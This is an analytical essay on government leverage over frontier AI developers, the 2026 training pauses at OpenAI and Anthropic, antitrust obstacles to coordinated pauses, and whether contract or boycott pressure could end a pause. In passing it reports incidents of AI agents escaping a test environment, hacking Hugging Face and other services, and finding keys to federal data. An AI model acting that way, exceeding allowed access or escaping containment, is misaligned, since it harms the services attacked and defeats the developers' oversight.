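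Public research computers give the government even less leverage over frontier developers. The National Science Foundation's main program for sharing AI computing power with academics, a pilot that began in 2024, relies partly on donations from companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Losing access could stop a university project but would have little effect on a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in compute commitments.

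### The government's stake in Intel

On August 7, 2025, Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his investments in Chinese companies. The two men met four days later. On August 22 Intel agreed to sell the government a stake of almost 10 percent for $8.9 billion, which came from grants the government had already awarded but not yet paid.

The deal was partly a bargain that suited both sides. The government gained something from Intel, but Tan kept his job, Trump began praising him, and Intel received money sooner and with fewer conditions. The unpaid grants gave officials strong leverage because Intel was short of cash and had already planned around the money.

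The Intel stake gives the government little control over AI developers. The government has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. More importantly, Intel makes few of the chips that train frontier models. A similar stake in Nvidia would be more useful, because officials might influence which customers received scarce chips first. But the government had already used its power over licenses to obtain a revenue-sharing deal from Nvidia without owning shares.

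### Chinese pressure to use Huawei's chips

Chinese officials have tried to direct developers' choice of chips more systematically. They want to make the country less dependent on American technology, especially Nvidia's, and to create demand for domestic chips such as Huawei's Ascend. They apply much of this pressure through private guidance to companies, so its exact terms are hard to establish.

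DeepSeek is the best-known example. In August 2025, the *Financial Times* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that officials had encouraged the company to train the successor to its R1 model on Huawei's Ascend chips after R1 became famous that January. DeepSeek had persistent technical problems and could not complete a successful training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's for inference, the less demanding work of running a finished model.

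According to the same report, these problems were the main reason DeepSeek missed a planned May launch. The report relies on unnamed sources, who also said that labeling data had taken longer than expected, so the government's pressure probably explains only part of the delay. Still, the pressure did harm that a public boycott might not have done. DeepSeek kept its access to compute but lost months because the government had steered it toward the wrong kind.

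China's pressure on chip buyers widened during 2025. In July its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. News organizations then reported that officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20. In September they reported that the regulator had told large technology firms to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China. Reuters reported in November that the government had told state-funded data centers to use only domestic AI chips. Around the same time, the *Financial Times* reported that some provinces were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centers that used domestic chips.

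In 2026 the government allowed exceptions. Reuters reported in January that the government had approved purchases of Nvidia's H200 by several large companies, and purchases by DeepSeek on conditions that officials were still settling. In February a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's most advanced chips, despite American export controls. DeepSeek released a preview of that model, V4, in April, adapted to run on Huawei's chips.

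If the official was right, the pressure had changed how DeepSeek ran its models before it changed how the company trained its best ones. Chinese officials also seem to have adjusted their demands when domestic chips were not good enough. They could do this without publicly admitting that the earlier guidance had failed.

An American company can sue when officials go too far, and Anthropic's suppliers could publicly disagree with Hegseth. A Chinese developer has much less room to sue or to disagree publicly. But DeepSeek's experience is limited evidence about how a developer would respond to demands about the use of its models, because Beijing was asking companies to change suppliers to promote national self-reliance, while Hegseth was trying to isolate a company over contract terms.

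### How quiet, quick and reversible each lever is

| Lever | Has a government used it to gain something from an AI or chip company? | Deniable? | Quick? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public secondary boycott | Tried against Anthropic, which kept its two restrictions | No | Yes, if suppliers obey | Officially, but customers may not return |
| Private pressure on a cloud or chip supplier | Yes in China; no known US case | Yes | Days for existing service, months for new capacity | Mostly, unless another customer takes the capacity |
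| Export controls | Yes, from Nvidia; Anthropic also made a commitment | Partly, when officials delay a license | Yes | Yes, by letter |
| Land, power and permits | Yes in China, through power prices; no well-known US case | Yes | Usually months or years | Easily before construction, with difficulty afterward |
| Public research compute | No known case | Yes | Fairly | Yes |
| Government shareholding | Yes, from Intel | No | Weeks | Slowly, by selling the shares |

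No American cases of officials privately pressuring suppliers are known, but that is weak evidence that none exist, because a supplier could easily hide its reasons for withholding compute. Compute is scarce, and data centers often open late. Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might "prioritize their own compute needs" over Anthropic's. If one of them delivered new capacity six months late after a call from an official, outsiders would probably see an ordinary delay, and Anthropic might too.

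SpaceX is the supplier most exposed to this kind of pressure. It depends heavily on government launches, its Grok models compete with Claude, and after the first months of 2027 it can cancel its contracts with Anthropic on 90 days' notice. Anthropic expected to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity was available, nearly as much as Anthropic spent on all its compute in an average month of the third quarter. SpaceX would lose that income by canceling, so it has a strong reason to resist. But it could cancel without breaching the contracts, and it could say that it needed the chips for Grok.

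## How did the US government respond when AI companies slowed down in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their training in 2026 and held back some finished models. President Trump dismissed calls for an industry-wide slowdown, and one of his advisers told the companies they could slow down on their own if they wished but should expect nothing in return. The administration then agreed on voluntary safety commitments with the leading developers. This response was much milder than its treatment of Anthropic in February, but the companies had also stopped much less than a full pause would have required.

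### What stopped and what continued

Developers first pretrain a model on enormous amounts of data, from which it learns general patterns. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model practices tasks and the training process rewards good results. A company can halt one of these stages and continue the other, and it can keep selling its existing models throughout.

| Slowdown | What stopped | What continued | How long |
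|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release; its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs, other research, work on customer products | Two weeks for the first; the largest run was still on hold on August 18 |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models; higher-risk reinforcement learning; some new product features | Other training | Several weeks for the training; most of it had resumed by August 31 |
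| OpenAI, late September | Training of its latest models | Sales of existing models | No end date given |
| OpenAI, September 28 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of existing models | No end date given |
| Anthropic, announced November 30 | Pretraining of its next model; general release of new frontier models | Other research, sales of existing models | At least six weeks for pretraining, from November to January |

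OpenAI first slowed down after its models escaped from a controlled test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives as a second reason the company's early evidence that Astra, a model it was still developing, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack ability in its own safety framework.

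OpenAI used the two-week pause to isolate its research systems from the internet and extend its monitoring. It estimated that the monitoring alone added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered, and said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some Astra work was still waiting for safer systems in mid-August, after the pause had ended.

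Anthropic had similar trouble. It disclosed three incidents in July in which its agents took unauthorized actions, and on August 31 it revealed that it had paused some training and testing after them, according to OODAloop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. They could not return until their teams met set security standards. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes both companies' measures and adds, "But neither is stopping."

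OpenAI's September pause involved the government directly. On September 25 the company disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites, and within hours it stopped training its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that in one case agents found developer keys that gave access to Department of Education data. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again in future.

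Three days later, OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against the risk of unauthorized behavior.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic wanted better alignment and protection for its model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The November delay did not follow an incident. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. As an experiment,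 the company would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help build better ones.

The delay probably did little to slow AI progress overall. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, although he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. Anthropic's researchers could keep working on everything else in the meantime. The 14-day wait would matter more if Anthropic kept to it, pushing back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks in Lifland's model.

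Outsiders also have difficulty telling a pause from an ordinary gap in a company's schedule. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one model and would spend the six weeks refining it. Amodei's account contradicts this, since he describes a decision to require a higher standard. However, he did not publish the original schedule.

### "Go ahead"

Officials mostly reacted to what the companies' leaders were asking for. On September 12, between OpenAI's two training pauses, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Its sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), summarizes the plan. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly an employee's access, democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export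 controls. Anthropic promised to give evaluators this access whether or not other companies did.

Altman said OpenAI would match that commitment, and Elon Musk also agreed with Amodei's concerns. They had some support from their staff. In July, 1,134 employees of AI labs had signed a letter asking the government to build the means to control the pace of AI development, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026).

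Trump responded the next day at his golf resort in Ireland. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) quotes him saying that "negative forces" were bringing up dangers that would not happen. He conceded that "we can put guardrails" but returned to competition with China, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". On September 14 he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

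House Speaker Mike Johnson also opposed a moratorium because of China, though he wanted companies to take the lead in making AI safer. Vice President JD Vance said the administration was concerned about the risks, but that companies begging for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026). House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries wanted Congress to help slow development.

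On September 13, David Sacks, by then co-chair of the President's council of science advisers, wrote that companies considering slowing down on their own should "go ahead". He supported their "decision to be responsible" if the unreleased models were frightening enough, but told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also thought caution was in their own interest, because a company whose product enabled a damaging cyberattack could face enormous lawsuits. In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) describes Sacks as preferring product liability to a system of government approval.

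None of these remarks included a threat to cancel a contract or a demand that either company resume training. They were mainly about regulation and a general slowdown, which would affect every American developer at once. Of the administration figures quoted here, only Sacks directly addressed a company's own decision, and he approved of it. But he was an outside adviser who did not award contracts, so his approval did not guarantee how the Pentagon would act.

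After OpenAI's September pause, the agencies whose websites its agents had searched responded mildly. The SEC said the agents had accessed "no nonpublic information", and the Department of Education had found no effect on its site. Around the same time, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and that "they" wanted to stop the country's progress because it was leading China. He had just agreed with Chinese President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers, and it is unclear whether he meant OpenAI.

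The pauses evidently did not make OpenAI unwelcome at the Pentagon or Anthropic unwelcome at GSA. Michael praised ChatGPT three weeks after OpenAI announced its summer slowdown, and GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic after the company had disclosed its own training pause and called for the industry to slow down. Neither the praise nor the agreement concerned the pauses.

### Why the companies wanted an antitrust waiver

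A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to rivals. Amodei therefore asked for a waiver from US antitrust law so that competitors could coordinate, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

The Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Each developer can decide for itself to train less, even if it hopes others will follow. But an agreement among several developers to train less would hold back better products, which looks a lot like a cartel limiting its output. Felstead (2026) had warned in June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause Anthropic was then discussing.

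Good intentions might not be a sufficient defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had stopped its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court held that the association could not defend the rule by claiming that competition itself was harmful. AI companies would face less legal risk if they shared information about incidents or developed common tests than if they agreed on when to train their next models.

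About a week after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Associated Press, 2026) reports the claim that this could harm paying subscribers. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs based their complaint on public statements, citing Amodei's view that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one.

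The second quotation is weaker evidence than it sounds. Altman said OpenAI did not need an exemption "to begin the work of providing this confidence", meaning public confidence in the safety of frontier models, and a company can do that work alone. Courts also generally want evidence of an agreement, and several executives saying they like the same idea may not amount to one. But even a weak case is expensive to defend against, and lawyers may respond by telling executives to stop discussing the subject with competitors.

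The administration could not have removed this risk by itself. The Justice Department can tell companies that it does not intend to sue over a proposed arrangement, but that does not bind private plaintiffs such as these four. A full exemption would normally need an act of Congress. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defense against antitrust suits when they join certain voluntary agreements that the government has approved. But Congress designed that provision to help industry prepare for emergencies and increase production, so it would be an awkward basis for an agreement to produce less.

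Sacks opposed giving the companies such a waiver. In an interview covered by the Chinese news outlet 华尔街见闻 (*AI巨头喊放慢，是在跟美国政府讨价还价*), he said that safety is a company's basic responsibility and no reason to demand exemptions from antitrust or liability law. He suspected the companies of using safety to bargain with the government. Some of the industry's critics also opposed the waiver, but disagreed with him about the administration. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and discuss how to organize safety talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington".

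There is a reasonable case for refusing the waiver. Anthropic and OpenAI already lead the market, and an exemption that let them agree on when to release new models could also help them keep prices high and smaller rivals out. But without the waiver, a company that slows down risks being overtaken by its competitors. A government that wanted to discourage long pauses could therefore tell companies they may slow down, withhold the waiver, and rely on competition to keep the pauses short. The refusal has this effect whether or not Sacks intended it, and there is no sign that he did.

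### The White House accord

On September 29, the day after OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, AI executives met Trump in Washington. The meeting resulted in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Amodei wrote that the accord encouraged industry-wide steps similar to his proposal for outside evaluators.

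On December 3, the White House set deadlines for new safety measures at AI companies. Reuters reported that day, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

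Two weeks before the accord, Trump wrote that AI needed no guardrail except a strong president. Voluntary commitments let him accept some guardrails without a new law, and the measures with December and January deadlines do not limit how fast anyone trains AI models. An outside auditor might still make a later slowdown easier to defend, because a company could cite the auditor's findings as well as its own concerns.

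It is unclear whether companies gained contracts or other favors by taking part, but they had reasons to want the administration's goodwill. Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX all supply the Pentagon's classified networks, and Nvidia needs export licenses. The companies could have had these interests in mind even if no official mentioned them.

Anthropic's experience suggests that any reward was limited. Joining the accord did not get the Pentagon's designation lifted. GSA signed a new deal with the company a few weeks after the September meeting, but the discount was reason enough for a purchasing office to sign. Showing that the government offered the deal in exchange for joining the accord would require contract files or testimony from people in the negotiations.

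### Why the slowdowns gave officials little to object to

The government buys finished models. ChatGPT still worked when OpenAI stopped a training run, so an agency that had planned around the current version lost nothing. The Pentagon could reasonably care a great deal about Anthropic's two limits and very little about a six-week delay to the next Claude.

Some of the work also served the government's interests. Better security makes model weights harder for China or anyone else to steal, and OpenAI paused in September because agents had misbehaved on federal websites. If officials had pushed OpenAI to resume before it was ready, they would have shared the blame for the next incident. The administration had also shown in June, through its export controls on Anthropic's models, that it did not oppose every delay.

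Anthropic is the less useful of the two companies as a test of how the government responds to a slowdown. The Pentagon had already dropped Claude when Amodei announced the pretraining delay, so it had no contract left to threaten to cancel. The delay also became public only on November 30, which left officials a few days to respond before early December.

OpenAI is the better case because it was supplying the Pentagon's classified networks when it stopped training, and the Pentagon was relying on it to help replace Claude. The government therefore had more to threaten OpenAI with, but also more to lose from a dispute.

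Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had suggested that it might leave the AI race. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first. On the same day as his November essay, Altman, Brockman and OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. The paper also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and describes the most capable systems as increasingly vital to countries' security. An official worried about China would agree with much of both texts.

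Amodei estimated that the American lead over Chinese models was rarely more than six to twelve months. A six-week pause by every American developer would use up between about an eighth and a quarter of that lead if Chinese companies kept working. A delay by Anthropic alone would reduce the lead by less, since its American rivals could continue. A year-long pause by all of them could eliminate the lead, and Trump's stated objection to slowing down was that the United States might lose it.

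## Could this kind of pressure end a pause?

"Pause" here means a halt in training more capable models. US officials did not try to end any of the slowdowns of 2026, so contract pressure remains untested against a pause. But the dispute over Claude gives a fair idea of what each lever can do to a frontier developer and how such a company responds.

### What a paused company has to weigh

A company that has paused presumably thinks the pause is worth more than it costs. Government pressure adds to the cost. The company resumes when

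C + G > V

- C is what the pause costs even if the government does nothing. Customers move to rivals with newer models, the company keeps paying for chips it isn't fully using, and some researchers leave for places where they can train models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both acknowledged the competitive costs of slowing down, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026).
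- G is the cost the government adds. It equals the loss the government threatens, multiplied by the chance that the loss will really happen. Only losses that the company could avoid by resuming count.
- V is the value the company places on pausing, expressed in money. It includes a lower risk of disaster, time to fix a known problem, and the trust of staff and customers who expect the company to be careful.

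A threat works only if the company trusts the government to drop it once the company complies. Hegseth called his February 27 decision final. A company that believes that has no reason to give way, because it will lose the business whatever it does. It also has little reason to give way if it expects the government to return with another demand a month later.

C usually rises during a pause as rivals pull ahead, while V usually falls as the company fixes whatever made it stop. Most pauses would therefore end without any pressure, and officials who pressed a company in the last few weeks of a pause might take credit for a restart that was coming anyway.

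#### Two companies

Suppose two companies each pause for six months, a period in which each would normally take in revenue of 100. The numbers are invented, and they rest on these assumptions:

- For both companies, pausing costs 10 and is worth 16.
- The government threatens to cancel all its contracts. Each company sees a 90 percent chance that it will do so if the pause continues, and no chance if training resumes.
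- Company A gets 1 percent of its revenue from the government, and Company B gets 60 percent.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of pausing (C) | 10 | 10 |
| Government contracts at risk | 1 | 60 |
| Cost the government adds (G) | 0.9 | 54 |
| C + G | 10.9 | 64 |
| Value of pausing (V) | 16 | 16 |
| Result | Stays paused | Resumes |

The government has to add more than 6 to change either company's decision. If it can only cancel contracts, it will succeed only with a company that gets more than about 7 percent of its revenue from the government.

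Anthropic, which got less than 1 percent of its revenue from government agencies, resembles Company A. A start-up that builds models mainly for the military would resemble Company B, but its pause would affect the overall pace of AI much less. SpaceX is harder to classify because its AI business might earn little from the government, but the company as a whole depends heavily on government launch contracts. An official could threaten those contracts to get its AI division to resume training.

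#### Adding a boycott

Now suppose the government also threatens to make Company A's suppliers and contractor customers cut it off, which would cost A another 80 over the six months. Company A resumes if it thinks the chance of this is above about 6 percent. At 5 percent, the threat adds 4 to the expected cost of staying paused, bringing the total to 14.9, and the company stays paused. At 10 percent, the threat adds 8, bringing the total to 18.9, and the company resumes.

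The best argument that pressure could end a pause is that even a boycott that will probably fail can frighten a company if a successful one would ruin it.

The threat is much weaker if courts act quickly. A judge blocked Hegseth's ban on commercial activity after 27 days. If Company A expects a court to act that fast, its loss from a boycott would be about 12 instead of 80, and it would end its pause only if it thought the chance of a boycott was above 40 percent. The real threshold is probably lower, because some customers would not come back after the court ruled. Still, a company's confidence in the courts may matter as much as its confidence in its suppliers.

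#### What the numbers leave out

The example assumes that a company would compromise on safety to avoid a large enough loss. But a company that thought its next training run might cause a catastrophe could be willing to accept any loss short of bankruptcy to maintain the pause, and if it went bankrupt, it would not train the model either.

Pressure can also change V. If a company has told its staff that it paused for safety, resuming because of a threat would damage their trust in everything else it says. A public threat therefore gives the company a new reason to hold out, which a private one might not. But V can also fall if the company comes to believe that its pause achieves nothing because everyone else is continuing.

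### Why work is harder to start than to stop

Anthropic could have given the Pentagon what it wanted on February 27 by signing a document, without building anything new, because Claude was already running on the Pentagon's systems. Ending a pause requires the company to prepare data, commit large numbers of chips for weeks or months, and keep its researchers working hard on problems nobody can fully specify in advance.

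Most of the government's levers take something away, such as contracts, customers, chips or export licenses, so they are good for stopping work. In June, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to disable two models the same day. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier developer, calls regulatory coercion "generally destructive". It can hold back an uncooperative company but does not easily make any company more capable.

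The problem is clearest with a supplier boycott. If Amazon and Google stopped hosting Anthropic, the company would lose the chips it needed to resume training. Officials who wanted it to resume would need it to believe the threat of a boycott but would not want to carry it out, and the company might realize this.

Threats can produce effort, and employers often rely on them, but employers can usually tell whether the work is good. A government would find that hard with frontier research. jhallard describes experiments that succeed for reasons nobody understands, and ordinary-looking training runs that disappoint and take a long investigation to explain. If a company resumed work under pressure and its next model was mediocre, officials would not know whether its researchers had held back or been unlucky.

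In the same essay, jhallard imagines the government forcing Anthropic to retrain a model so that it stops refusing military requests. Employees stop working late, write more formally to one another, and spend time on paperwork to protect themselves. The company takes twice as long as usual to deliver the model, and the government never notices the slowdown.

This thought experiment is by somebody who knows the work, but it probably exaggerates what would happen after a pause. A company that gave up its pause would want to sell the resulting model, and its managers would have the same commercial reasons as their rivals to make it good. The reluctance would come from employees who had believed in the pause. There might be a lot of them at a company like Anthropic, which recruited many people through its safety mission.

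The government could pay only for results, for example by tying payments to a model's test scores. That would help, but jhallard warns that companies would aim for whatever officials can measure, such as benchmark rankings and compliance checklists.

#### What the government loses during a pause

The government loses nothing at first, because the models it already has keep working, but they fall behind as other models improve. jhallard calls access to an existing model "a depreciating asset" and expects such a model to fall behind the best commercial models within three months. Michael's remark that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude is consistent with this. Bot Mutiny quotes the D.C. Circuit, which was also thinking about updates when it wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

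Officials would therefore have little reason to object to a six-week pause. They would have much more reason to object to a year-long one, but they would probably find another supplier before it ended.

### Indirect routes

The government does not have to demand that a company resume. It can change the company's circumstances and wait.

#### Giving the work to a rival

The government's simplest step is to give the paused company's contracts to a competitor. The paused company might lose little revenue, but the competitor would also gain experience, government data and a better reputation with private customers. The government could go further by helping the competitor get chips, electricity or permits first. jhallard thinks officials would be tempted to pick a cooperative company that is behind and try to bring it to the frontier. That would be slow, because a company can put new chips to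 use fairly quickly but cannot easily acquire another company's unwritten knowledge.

Government support for a rival could undo Anthropic's promise to delay development. Under the company's safety policy, that promise now depends partly on Anthropic believing it leads the race, so it would lapse if the support put a rival ahead. Officials could end the commitment this way without ever mentioning it. Anthropic might still choose to pause, but it would have to justify doing so while behind.

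#### Investors and cloud partners

A company that stops training still has to pay for its compute. Its investors could refuse to provide more money, and its cloud suppliers could refuse to defer payments or to offer the spare capacity to someone else. To prompt these refusals, officials would only need to hint that the company's future looked uncertain.

How much this pressure affects the board depends on who controls the company. At Anthropic, the founders and an independent trust have enough control that an unhappy investor could not simply replace the chief executive. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which lets directors weigh the public interest alongside profit, so a director who supported a pause for safety reasons would have a reasonable defense against a shareholder lawsuit.

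jhallard describes a longer route. Investigations and threats reduce the company's value until it can't meet its compute commitments, the government rescues it, and officials ask for board seats in return. The new board can then appoint a chief executive who agrees with them. This is possible in principle, but it could take years, and investors' continued enthusiasm for Anthropic in 2026 suggests that the first step is harder than it sounds.

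#### Staff

A pause is hard on researchers who want to train the best models, and rivals can hire them easily because California does not enforce most non-compete agreements. Their departures raise C and leave the company less able to resume. But resuming under pressure could also drive away the people who cared most about the pause. In jhallard's scenario, three or four senior people leave within a month, starting with alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended. Reorganizing their teams then slows everyone else down.

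The government can directly influence where researchers work, because many of them depend on visas. It could delay renewals at one company and speed them up at another, or limit certain projects to people with security clearances. The export order of June 2026, which covered Anthropic's foreign staff, showed how exposed such employees are to government action. That order did not aim to end a pause, but similar restrictions could quickly make a paused company a much less attractive employer.

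#### Taking what already exists

If a company has trained a model but not released it, the government can ask for access. Granting access would not restart any training, and it might give the government less reason to object to the pause.

Whether the company agrees would depend on why it is withholding the model. Anthropic gave government partners access to Mythos before any general release because it mainly worried that criminals would use the model for cyberattacks. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of the risk of unauthorized behavior, and a model that ignores its instructions could be as dangerous at the Pentagon as elsewhere.

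If the company refused, an order under the Defense Production Act would be easier to defend here than an order to train something new. The company could still object that it does not sell the model to anyone.

The government might also want another developer to continue training from the paused company's weights. That would come closer to ending the pause than access alone, since the work would continue without the paused company. But the second developer would need to understand the first one's methods, many of which are known only to people who had chosen to stop.

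### Ending a pause or making it irrelevant

When one company pauses and its rivals continue, the government can usually get what it wants from the rivals without ending the pause. As jhallard points out, the leading developers overtake one another every few weeks, so the Pentagon would rarely have to wait long for a model as good as the one it had missed.

This explains why officials could be so relaxed about the pauses of 2026. It also means that a company could resist every threat, keep its pause going, and still barely slow AI development. Safety researchers who ask whether a pause would survive government pressure also have to ask whether it would accomplish anything. It might, for instance, give the company time to secure its own models or set an example, but those benefits are smaller than slowing the whole field.

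Government pressure would be less likely to end a pause if every leading American developer stopped at once. Company A would lose fewer customers, so its cost of pausing would fall from 10 to perhaps 3. The pause would also do more good, so its value would rise from 16 to perhaps 20. The government would then have to add more than 17 to the cost of pausing to change A's mind, instead of 6. Canceling contracts would work only on a company that got at least about 19 percent of its revenue from the government, and the boycott threat would need about a 20 percent chance of success.

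The government would also have no American substitute for the models it wanted. It could not credibly threaten to drop every supplier, and boycotting them all would wreck the industry it was trying to speed up.

But a joint pause is vulnerable in a way that a single company's pause is not, because the government needs to persuade only one developer to leave. It could offer large contracts, faster permits or protection from lawsuits, and the first company to accept would have the market to itself for a while. For the others, pausing would again mean losing business to a competitor. The companies separately accepted the Pentagon's terms in 2026, which is a bad sign for a pause that depends on all of them refusing such offers. An agreement with outside inspection and penalties for leaving would be harder to break, but it would also look more like coordination that antitrust law forbids.

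Calling a joint pause a protest would probably not solve the antitrust problem. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers in Washington who represented poor defendants jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect the boycott from antitrust law. AI companies could argue that they were not seeking more money, but a court might note that a pause would spare them all the cost of competing.

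The government therefore has many ways to hurt one paused company but little need to use them. It would have a strong need to end a long pause by the whole industry, especially if Chinese developers kept working. But the tools it used in 2026 would be least effective against an industry-wide pause, and officials would be most likely to ask Congress for new powers then.

### The legal position of a paused developer

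Neither court that ruled on Anthropic's designation considered a pause. Their reasoning still gives a paused company and its lawyers something to work with.

#### Is a pause a supply-chain risk?

Section 3252 is a poor fit for a pause, because a company that publicly stops training new models does nothing to the systems the Pentagon already runs. Lin's narrow reading of the statute would protect such a company, and according to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under Section 3252. A pause is even further from sabotage than Anthropic's restrictions were, because it does not limit how the Pentagon can use the models it has.

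Section 4713 is more dangerous for the company, because of the D.C. Circuit majority's broad reading of "manipulate" and "deny".

A government lawyer could use that reading against a company that was withholding a finished model, because controlling the model's distribution and refusing to allow its use comes close to the majority's definition. The lawyer would have more trouble with a company that had only stopped training, since its existing model would work as well as before and a model that hasn't been trained has no function to deny. The lawyer's best argument would be that the company had stopped maintaining its product, leaving the Pentagon with an aging model.

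The statute also requires the agency to find that excluding the company is necessary to reduce the risk. Excluding a developer because it won't supply its next model guarantees that the Pentagon won't get that model. The government could answer that it needs a supplier that will keep improving its models, and that switching to one all at once is safer than relying on a company that might stop again. The majority accepted similar reasoning when it let Hegseth make "a clean break" with Anthropic rather than examine each use of Claude.

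So the Pentagon could perhaps exclude a developer that pauses from its contractors' defense work under Section 4713, at least while the ruling stands. In her dissent, Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk a designation of its own. Those demands could include continuing to train. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's request for a rehearing similarly objects that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. If the full court agrees to hear the case, as Morse expects, it could adopt Henderson's narrower reading.

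The company might also wait months for officials to answer its objections. Anthropic received the Pentagon's supporting materials on March 19, and Hegseth rejected its request for reconsideration on June 3. The D.C. Circuit held that this later exchange made any failure to give prior notice harmless. A company that had planned a six-month pause could spend half of it excluded before getting an answer.

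#### Is a pause protected speech?

A company's decision to stop training is mostly conduct, while its explanation of that decision is speech. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006). Law schools had limited military recruiters' access to students to protest the military's exclusion of openly gay people. Congress threatened to withhold federal money from their universities, and the schools argued that this violated the First Amendment. The Court unanimously ruled against them. It reasoned that the First Amendment protected the schools' explanation but not the restriction itself, because onlookers would not know why recruiters were interviewing off campus unless the schools told them.

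If a company stops a training run without comment, outsiders can't tell whether it is worried about safety, short of chips or between models. A court would therefore probably let the government respond to the pause itself, for example by buying from someone else. But the government could not punish the company for an essay explaining why it had paused or urging others to do the same.

That line would be difficult to apply, because most companies that pause for safety reasons explain themselves in public. The two courts in Anthropic's case would probably approach the problem differently:

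- In the D.C. Circuit, a company that had campaigned for AI safety for years would probably lose, as Anthropic did, if the government acted only after it stopped delivering models.
- Under Lin's test, the government might have to prove that it would have done the same to a company that paused in silence. Trump's remarks about people who want to slow AI down might help the company here, but they would not be enough alone.

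A government that kept retaliatory language out of its orders could avoid much of this trouble. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California distinguished Anthropic's case from *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump*, a 2026 decision in which the Ninth Circuit ruled for the government. The executive order in the Ninth Circuit case contained no retaliatory language and had a legitimate basis in national security, so hostile remarks in the accompanying talking points did not prove retaliation. An order that cited only late deliveries and outdated models would have a good chance of surviving a court challenge.

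The government could also write future contracts that require a developer to deliver an improved model every six months or return part of its payment. A developer that accepted this term and then paused would be in breach, almost regardless of its reasons. No such term in the Pentagon's agreements has become public, but most of their text remains secret. A company that thinks it may need to pause should read the delivery terms as carefully as the usage terms.

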